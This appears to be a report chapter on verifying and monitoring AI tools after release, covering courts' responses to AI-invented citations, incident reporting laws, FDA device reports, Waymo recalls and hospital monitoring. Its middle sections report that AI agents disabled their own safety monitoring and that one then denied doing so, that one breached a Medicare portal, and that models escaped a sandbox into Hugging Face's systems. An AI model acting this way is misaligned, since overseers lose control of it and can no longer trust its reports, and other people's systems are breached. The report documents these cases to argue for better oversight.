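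The English High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025. In one, a dispute about housing for a homeless man, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The barrister denied using AI to draft her document. The court did not have to decide whether she had, because she would be in contempt either for deliberately inventing the cases or for falsely denying that she had used AI. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings but referred both lawyers to their regulators.

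The judges also said that guidance alone was not enough. They expected heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make lawyers comply, and warned that future hearings would examine whether they had. In *Elden v HMRC* (2026), a tax tribunal similarly held that the person who relies on AI is responsible for the accuracy of the result. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell cite this decision and think the principle should apply beyond the law.

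American appeals courts have since rejected two possible excuses. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes *Farris* (2026), in which the court held that lawyers must verify citations "no matter the tools" they use. The lawyer there had used CoCounsel, a product sold specifically to lawyers. Schwartz's surprise was at least believable in early 2023, but in *Fletcher v Experian* (2026) another court rejected ignorance as an excuse because so many news stories and training courses had covered the problem. Selbst hoped for this process, in which shared reports turn a mysterious error into one that a reasonable user can foresee.

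### Why the rule formed so quickly

Invented citations are unusually easy to expose. Lawyers file them in public documents, and the other side has a strong reason to check them, because a false citation damages the case of the lawyer who filed it. The judge may check them too. When a patient's oximeter reads too high, nobody has a similar incentive to check the reading.

Checking also costs very little. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup service from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, where a user types in a citation and sees whether the case exists. Developers can check a whole document at once against more than 18 million citations. Finally, a lawyer signs the filing, so the court knows whom to hold responsible even if it never learns which tool produced the error.

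Lawyers also already had a duty to make sure that the cases they cited were real, which makes the example a little less encouraging for other professions. Courts applied that duty to a new tool much as they would have applied it to an unreliable junior. They did not have to invent a precaution, test it and persuade anyone that it was worth the trouble. A firm that lets an AI tool summarise 10,000 documents has no comparable rule to follow, because no partner ever reread everything that the juniors had summarised.

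The lookup also catches only the crudest error. To find out whether a real case supports her point, a lawyer has to read it. A service called a citator can tell her whether a later court has overturned it, but commercial citators require a subscription. Hicks also cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these mistakes. They leave no false citation for the opponent to find, and an opponent who did notice them would have no reason to complain.

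### Why lawyers still break it

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material since 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that it contained 2,334 decisions. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

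Most of these people were not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 people representing themselves and 587 entries involving lawyers among the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. In Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally found that 64% of his 100 confirmed or suspected entries involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. People representing themselves have no professional body to train them, and many use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer, so a professional standard will do little about their errors.

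Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Half of the law firms had one lawyer, and another 40% had between two and 25. She points to heavy workloads, little support staff, and lawyers who never saw the warnings. Small firms may be no more careless than large ones, since most American law firms are small and nobody knows how many filings firms of each size prepare with AI. But a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to check her draft.

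Some lawyers probably trusted products that vendors had sold them as safe. Many legal research tools retrieve real documents and then write an answer from them, which reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such errors in 17% to 33% of answers from leading tools. Current tools may well do better, but greater reliability can also make checking feel pointless. A lawyer who has checked fifty good citations in a row will be tempted to skip the next one.

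The penalties may also be too small to change habits. Vaquill AI found a median penalty of $3,000 among the American entries that involved lawyers and gave a sum of money. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and she saves an hour by not checking, she comes out ahead financially unless her chance of such a penalty is above 10%. This ignores the embarrassment and the harm to her client, which may matter much more. Some courts have become harsher. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, November 2026) describes a lawyer who lost the right to appear before that court after a submission full of inaccuracies and mistaken citations.

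The problem may now be shrinking. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. He also doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, which is reasonable given that American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year.

But the recent totals are probably incomplete. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 944 decisions were issued before 2026, yet at the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the whole database at about 712. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 of the older decisions later, and he may do the same for 2026.

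Even a real fall would have several possible explanations. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If people used AI for 30% more filings, and judges were as likely as before to write about the errors, then the error rate per filing fell by about 37%:

(376 / 462) / 1.3 ≈ 0.63

If judges stopped writing about some invented citations, the error rate may not have fallen at all. The database also never included invented citations that nobody noticed or that lawyers caught before filing.

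ASRS collects near misses of that second kind. A lawyer who catches an invented case in her draft learns something about the tool, but she has no reason to tell anyone outside her firm. The closest thing lawyers have to the pilots' protection is possible leniency after an error has reached a court. The *Fletcher* court, for instance, wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. A bar association or insurer that could promise confidentiality might learn much more from near misses, especially about the bad summaries and weak arguments that never come to a judge's attention.

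### Public databases of AI failures

General collections of AI failures rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, groups news stories and other public reports by event. One entry, on a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, draws on 45 reports. Its editors write that OpenAI "allegedly" did not alert the police after its systems had flagged the suspect's violent chats with ChatGPT. They word this carefully because they work from what others have published and have no power to demand records.

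Such a database is useful for learning what kinds of failure have happened, but it is a poor guide to how common they are, because journalists write about shootings and not about routine errors such as a lease summary that leaves out a break clause.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried to make reports easier to compare. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 items that a report could contain. Seven of them, including a description of the incident and the harm, are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. Because the framework is voluntary, it can make the reports that people choose to file more consistent, but it does not give them a reason to file more.

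### What the law requires developers to report

Legislators have started to require reports from the companies that build AI.

| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
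| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | Depends on rules now postponed to December 2027 or later |

California's deadline drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives providers ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

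A solicitor will learn little from these laws about the AI tools she uses. California's covers "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe. An invented citation falls far below that threshold. The reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests, although the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. High-risk systems under the EU Act include tools for hiring and credit scoring, so Article 73 should eventually cover more everyday professional work.

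The laws also differ from ASRS in who reports and why. Developers report because they may be fined otherwise. They know the most about the model but often will not know what went wrong in a customer's office. The nurse or clerk who saw the error has no duty to report under these provisions and usually nothing to gain by doing so.

### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

Someone may also find a fault in a model before it has hurt anyone. In software security, researchers who find a weakness have long had agreed ways to tell the maker, and many companies pay for such reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs something similar. Outsiders who find a flaw in a model often don't know whom to tell, and may fear that the company will close their account or sue them for breaking its terms of use.

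They propose a standard report form, so that a developer can see which system is affected and reproduce the fault. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, not only security holes, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Their third proposal is a centre that passes reports on to everyone they concern, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. A similar centre would have helped in 1974, when United's warning didn't reach other airlines.

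The promise not to sue serves roughly the same purpose as the FAA's waiver. A developer could still ignore a report, but if a coordinating centre held a dated copy, the developer could hardly claim later that the problem was unforeseeable. A professional body could also send its members' findings to the centre. If fifty firms reported that a model tended to drop the exceptions from indemnity clauses, the developer would learn of a pattern that no single firm could have demonstrated.

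### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has published an unusual number of its own failures. By 16 October 2026, it had described 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers and customers can learn from these accounts what to guard against. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and without knowing how many tasks its agents carried out, readers can't tell whether 19 cases is a very low failure rate or a worrying one. They also can't assume that a company that publishes no cases has fewer failures, because it may be looking less hard for them.

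People affected by an AI incident may not learn of it for months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but Australia's government did not hear of it until September. Until then, the portal's operators could not look for the weakness the agent had used or check whether anyone else had used it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Since nobody was injured, even California's law might not have required a report.

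Later in October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. If OpenAI cannot explain what happened even with the weights, the logs and the people who trained the model, access to internals is evidently not enough to establish a cause, at least with present methods.

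### Finding the cause from outside

Outsiders have had one chance to investigate a serious incident at OpenAI for themselves. During internal testing, the company's models got around the limits on their internet access, escaped their sandbox and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating the incident but could not query the model. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators also could not directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

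Each gap kept investigators from answering a different kind of question. An investigator who can query the model can put it back in the same situation, change one instruction and see whether it behaves differently. Without that access, she can describe what the model did but has trouble showing why. Infrastructure data would show which systems the agents reached and when, but without direct access to the data, she presumably has to rely on whatever records the company selects.

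Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on access and legal protections in advance, rather than negotiate during an incident. Evaluators would get any further information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. Aviation investigators have had stronger access for decades, because airliners carry flight recorders and airlines cannot withhold the data.

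Professionals who use AI tools often lack even basic records. Vaquill AI found that courts had identified the tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The same check catches invented citations whichever tool produced them, but a profession needs to know the tool to work out which products its members should avoid. A firm can keep better records without the developer's help by noting the tool, version, instructions and output whenever it finds a serious error. It needs to do this promptly, because the vendor may replace the model before anyone tries to reproduce the error.

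## Surveillance of AI tools after release

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a failure and writing it down. Surveillance tracks how a product performs for as long as people use it, so it should also catch failures that nobody has noticed. Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for monitoring medical algorithms the way drugs are monitored, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. Most public data on how medical AI performs after release still consists of incident reports.

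### What the FDA's device reports contain

The most studied system is MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports. Manufacturers must report, usually within 30 days, any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have similar duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, made the first systematic study of MAUDE's reports on AI devices. They matched AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023 with reports from the same years, which gave them 823 devices and 943 reports.

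Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in patient samples, and the other measures blood glucose with a phone app. (Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the top four product types in their table make up only 82%.) The two products may not be worse than the rest, since their makers may report more diligently. As with drug reports, a regulator can calculate a proportional reporting ratio from MAUDE but not a rate of harm.

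None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. About 32% lacked a date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant because the same software may work well in one hospital and badly in another.

Some entries are also misleading. The two deaths listed in MAUDE were both of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither report gives any reason to blame the device. A report classed as an injury describes a heart scan that wrongly came back clear, which the manufacturer traced to a mistake by its own analyst. Several reported malfunctions of the glucose monitor were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

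In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI devices to see whether the AI was related to the reported problem. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to AI, and another 148 (34.5%) lacked the information to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

The reports offer some evidence on careful use. Of 266 reports on AI devices from 2015 to 2021, 18 described user errors and 248 described device problems. Ten of the 18 involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248. Part of the difference may arise because people have little reason to report their own mistakes when nobody was hurt.

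### Why training data never appears

MAUDE contains nothing about the people whose data a manufacturer used to train a device, although a mismatch between them and a hospital's patients is one of the best-known causes of failure. The reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, and each report describes something that happened to one patient. The form offers no way to report that a tool trained on young, obese men is being used on older, thinner ones. The nurse who files a report is also unlikely to know who was in the training data.

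Errors in probability are invisible for a similar reason. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no single patient's result proves this, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease can still be healthy. Finding the fault requires comparing all 100 predictions with the diagnoses. Doctors who find a tool useless may also stop looking at it without filing a report.

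Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data, the setting where people use it, and its performance. These reports would fill the largest gap in MAUDE. But a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has started using the device on a different ward, and so couldn't report the change.

### Recalls and clinical evidence

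A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a report, because a manufacturer or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. The correction is often a software update, so a recalled device may stay in use. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43.

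| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Recalls were three times as common among devices without a clinical study as among those with one. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how many of the devices included hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products.

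Ren and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a statistical model. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. Missing information about studies raised the estimated hazard of recall by a factor of 1.39, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. They still count this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true factor was above 1. Their method also deliberately shrinks weak associations, so the real effect could be larger than estimated. A hospital has reason to prefer a device with a clinical study, but 43 recalls are too few to show how much protection the study gives.

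Public reports may also give little warning. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in the cohort. Their search may have missed some reports filed under other names.

A separate study of 950 devices found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. MedTech Dive reports that about 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation, so hospitals should probably watch a new device most closely in its first year. However, many AI devices are recent and have had little time for a late recall. The lead author also said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials, but this alone shows little because the same is true of AI devices overall.

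Reports and recalls have been rarer for AI devices than for other devices that reached the market by the same route, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Either the AI devices are safer or people are worse at noticing when they fail, and nobody can tell which without counting how often the devices are used.

### Driverless cars, where somebody counts the miles

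Unlike MAUDE, the data on driverless taxis include a measure of total use, the number of miles driven, so crash rates can be calculated. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo produced this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it does not decide which crashes to count. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report every crash with an alleged injury, and can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. Waymo also publishes its mileage and the official ID number of each crash, so outsiders can redo the calculation, although they have to rely on Waymo for the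 mileage. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers, mostly by its own staff. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

The most debatable step is the adjustment to the human crash rate. People don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo assumed that 32% of human injury crashes were missing and raised the human rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) instead of 3.77, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74% fewer injury crashes.

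The comparison is also limited to surface streets in cities without much snow, and Waymo has not driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths. The comparison averages all the software versions the company has used. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes over the next 10 million miles, there would be about 13 such crashes instead of 7, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%.

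In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The crash rate could not have shown this problem. More such incidents followed, and on 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then halted freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year.

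A week later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The recalls affected its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had already finished the update for hand signals but was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to keep the cars from passing stopped school buses, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

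Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as injury crashes even if the comparison had covered freeways. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone is still dangerous, and regulators learned of this problem through individual incidents. The school-bus investigation also shows why remedies should be tested in the exact situation that prompted them, since a good overall crash rate does not prove that they worked.

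### How a hospital or firm can monitor a tool

An ordinary user can monitor an AI tool on a much smaller scale. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) offers hospitals templates for testing a tool locally, tying each performance measure to an action, and deciding who is responsible. Nobody has validated the templates yet, but the steps are mostly common sense and require only black-box access.

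Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It first records the tool's version and settings, the date it started using them, and the scanners that supply the images. Without this record, nobody can later connect a change in results to a change in the tool.

The hospital then puts together a fixed test set of old X-rays with known answers, including plenty of collapsed lungs. It keeps these away from the vendor and runs them through the tool every month and after each update. A tool of this kind should give the same answers every time if its software has not changed, so different answers mean that something has changed, even if the vendor has not announced it.

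The test set cannot reveal drift caused by new scanners, different patients or careless staff, because its X-rays never change. The hospital also has to compare the tool's outputs with confirmed diagnoses in current patients, including those the tool did not flag. Otherwise it will not count the collapsed lungs that the tool missed.

This comparison can take a long time. Suppose the tool's sensitivity was 90% when the hospital bought it, and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual formula for the number of confirmed positive cases is

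n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. If 1% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, the hospital needs about 6,900 X-rays to get 69 positive cases. At 100 X-rays a week that takes well over a year. A fall from 90% to 85% is harder to detect and would take about 250 positive cases, or 25,000 X-rays.

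The hospital should also decide in advance what result will make it act, so that nobody can explain away a bad one afterwards. With 69 positive cases, it could choose between these two rules:

| Alarm if the tool misses | False alarm if sensitivity is still 90% | Alarm if sensitivity has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 8% | 84% |
| 12 or more | 4% | 75% |

(The formula is slightly more optimistic than these exact figures because the number of misses has to be a whole number.) A missed collapsed lung can kill, so this hospital might prefer the stricter rule and accept more false alarms. But even with the second rule, a tool that never gets worse has a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm in twelve separate checks. The first alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, and perhaps to a second reader for every X-ray, before anyone abandons the tool.

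If the alarm turns out to be real, someone needs the authority to switch the tool off, and staff need to be able to work without it. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had turned off its Epic sepsis model in April 2020, because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. The software had not changed, so testing it again on a fixed set of cases would not have revealed the problem. A sudden rise in the number of alerts can reveal such a problem within days, long before the hospital has enough confirmed cases to measure sensitivity.

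### When the vendor changes the tool

General-purpose models change more often. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy in telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the newer version was less likely to work through the problem in steps when asked. Similar changes could affect the many professionals who rely on carefully worded instructions that they tested on an earlier version.

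An AI tool's performance can change even when the model does not. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users had complained, but the company's tests had not detected the problem. Recording the model version would not have helped a firm using Claude, and a monthly run of the firm's test set would probably have missed the fault too. The firm could still have learned something if its staff had noted the date and time of odd answers.

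A medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which states what the manufacturer may change later and how it will test each kind of change. It can then make those changes without a new application. A plan might allow the maker of the X-ray tool to retrain it on images from new scanners, but not to add a new diagnosis. As Ardic and Dinc explain, the plan also links updates to monitoring, so that poor results in use trigger a response.

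Freezing the software keeps old evidence valid, but Ardic and Dinc note that a tool may need updates as patients and equipment change. The FDA's approval covers the manufacturer's plan, not the results at a particular hospital, so the hospital still needs its own tests. A law firm has no equivalent protection when its chatbot vendor changes the model. It can ask for a contract that guarantees advance notice and time to test the new version before the vendor withdraws the old one.

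### Registries and the duty to monitor in Europe

Small users can get answers faster by pooling their results. A hospital that sees ten confirmed cases a year would need about seven years to collect 69. Fifty such hospitals together would collect them in less than two months.

The American College of Radiology's national registry, Assess-AI, collects the outputs of AI tools, radiologists' reports and details of the scans from different departments, and lets each department compare its results with those of others. A department can see whether a tool's outputs differ from its radiologists' reports unusually often, and whether the differences involve a particular scanner.

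The radiologist's report is a convenient but imperfect standard. If the radiologist saw the AI's answer first and went along with it, the two will agree even when both are wrong. A registry could partly correct for this by checking a sample of cases against biopsies or later scans. It should also report results for each site, because a tool with good average results can still work badly at some hospitals, as tests of Epic's sepsis model showed.

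Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release, and to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Some of the data may come from users, and Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions and tell the provider about risks. Like the duty to report incidents, Article 72 depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so in practice it will start to apply in December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

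Medical devices will still be monitored until then. Ardic and Dinc point out that the EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after release and, where appropriate, to follow up with clinical studies. The larger gap is in office work. A general assistant that summarises leases will usually not count as high-risk, so neither set of rules will require anyone to track how often it leaves something out.

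### Free-form output

A firm that wants to track this itself has a harder job than the hospital. The hospital can usually confirm from a later scan whether a lung had collapsed, but a lease has no single right summary for the firm to check against. The same model may also word its answer differently each time, so a changed answer on a fixed test set does not show that the vendor has changed anything.

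The firm can make the task more manageable by counting specific errors, such as a wrong date, a wrong sum or a missing break clause. For omissions that require judgement, it can have lawyers review a random sample. But reviewers make mistakes, and those mistakes hide changes in the tool. Suppose 5% of summaries have a serious omission. A reviewer notices 80% of these and also wrongly criticises 5% of the good summaries. She will report problems in

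0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%

of summaries. If the true rate doubles to 10%, her figure rises only to 12.5%. With a perfect reviewer, the firm would need about 150 summaries to detect the doubling, using the same formula as the hospital. With this reviewer it needs about 390.

Two lawyers could review each summary separately and discuss any disagreements, which improves accuracy but roughly doubles the cost. The firm could also use a second AI model, which is cheap enough to review every summary. However, that model may miss the same kinds of errors as the first, and its vendor may update it too, so lawyers would have to keep checking a sample of its reviews.

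Outcomes are little help, because a missing break clause may not matter until the tenant wants to leave, which could be years later or never. The firm could instead track how much its lawyers correct the summaries before using them, but corrections could fall because the tool has improved or because the lawyers have stopped reading carefully. To find out which, the firm can occasionally insert a summary with a known omission and see whether anyone catches it, provided that someone corrects the error before it reaches a client.

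## Surveys of practice and mock-jury experiments

A court that judges professionals by custom will want to know how many of them test and monitor their AI tools. Surveys provide rough estimates for hospitals. Researchers have also given members of the public hypothetical malpractice cases to find out what conduct they would consider careless.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. The 2024 survey included questions about hospitals' predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals reported what share of these models they had tested for accuracy and for bias on their own patients' data, and what share they monitored after installation.

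Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that 58.1% of hospitals using machine learning models monitored all or most of them, and about 79% monitored at least a few. Since 2023, testing for accuracy had risen from 62.6% to 70.7%, and testing for bias from 45% to 56.9%.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but put monitoring at 53.3%, probably because it also counted hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record. Most hospitals carried out either all three kinds of check on most or all of their models (46.7%) or none of them on that scale (32.6%).

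The survey also shows which hospitals do less. These are the shares that checked all or most of their models in 2024:

| Type of hospital | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
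| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a larger system makes the biggest difference, presumably because hospitals in a system can share specialists and test results. The gap also widened between 2023 and 2024, as accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in system hospitals but fell from 44% to 41% in independent ones.

Monitoring is therefore only just customary among American hospitals, and the full set of checks is not. A small independent hospital could truthfully say that most hospitals like it don't monitor their models. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could say much the same about radios but still lost. The hospital has a better excuse, because radios were cheap and a small hospital may need years to collect enough cases for a useful test, unless it could have joined a registry.

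The custom may also be out of date already, because the questions about testing covered only predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, mostly to write notes from recordings of appointments. Use of generative AI tools built into the health record, the only kind counted in 2024, nearly doubled from 31.5% that year to 61% in 2025. Some hospitals with little practice at testing adopted generative AI early. Among those that carried out none of the three checks on most of their predictive models, 28% were already using it in 2024.

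### What people say and what they do

These figures are self-reported. One person answers for the whole hospital, and in 2024 between 15% and 21% of respondents, depending on the question, did not know the answer to the questions about testing. Huang and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. A hospital that reports a model as "tested for accuracy" could have run a study like Michigan's test of the sepsis model or only glanced at the vendor's dashboard.

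Nearly half of hospitals did not respond, and those tended to be smaller, more rural and more often independent. The researchers gave extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this cannot correct for unmeasured differences. For example, hospitals that neglect their AI tools may also be less likely to answer surveys about them. If 58% of responding hospitals monitor their models but only 40% of the others do, the figure for all hospitals is about 49% (0.515 × 58 + 0.485 × 40), which is less than a majority.

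Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 software developers for a report published in January 2026. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking software and has a commercial interest in this result. But people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so the share who always check may be even lower.

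Experiments can show what people do, at least in a laboratory. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them had looked at the images, so they could have truthfully said in a survey that they checked the AI's output.

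### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

Legal scholars once expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual advice from an AI, because the law tends to protect standard treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this expectation on American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

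In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so physicians' opinions matter more there than the public's. The average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose the doctor gave.

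| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Large dose, as AI advised | Large dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added only 0.68. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose because the AI recommended it therefore scored higher than one who gave the standard dose against its advice, which is nearly the reverse of what the scholars had feared.

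Tobia and colleagues predicted that the advantage of following AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but so far it has shrunk. Among American adults in 2023, the advantage was 0.42 points, about a third of what it had been, and the two doctors just described received practically the same rating. The wording of the question had changed slightly, so some of the drop may not reflect a change of opinion. The advantage averaged 0.50 points among German physicians and was about 0.19 points among German adults.

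### When the AI flagged what the radiologist missed

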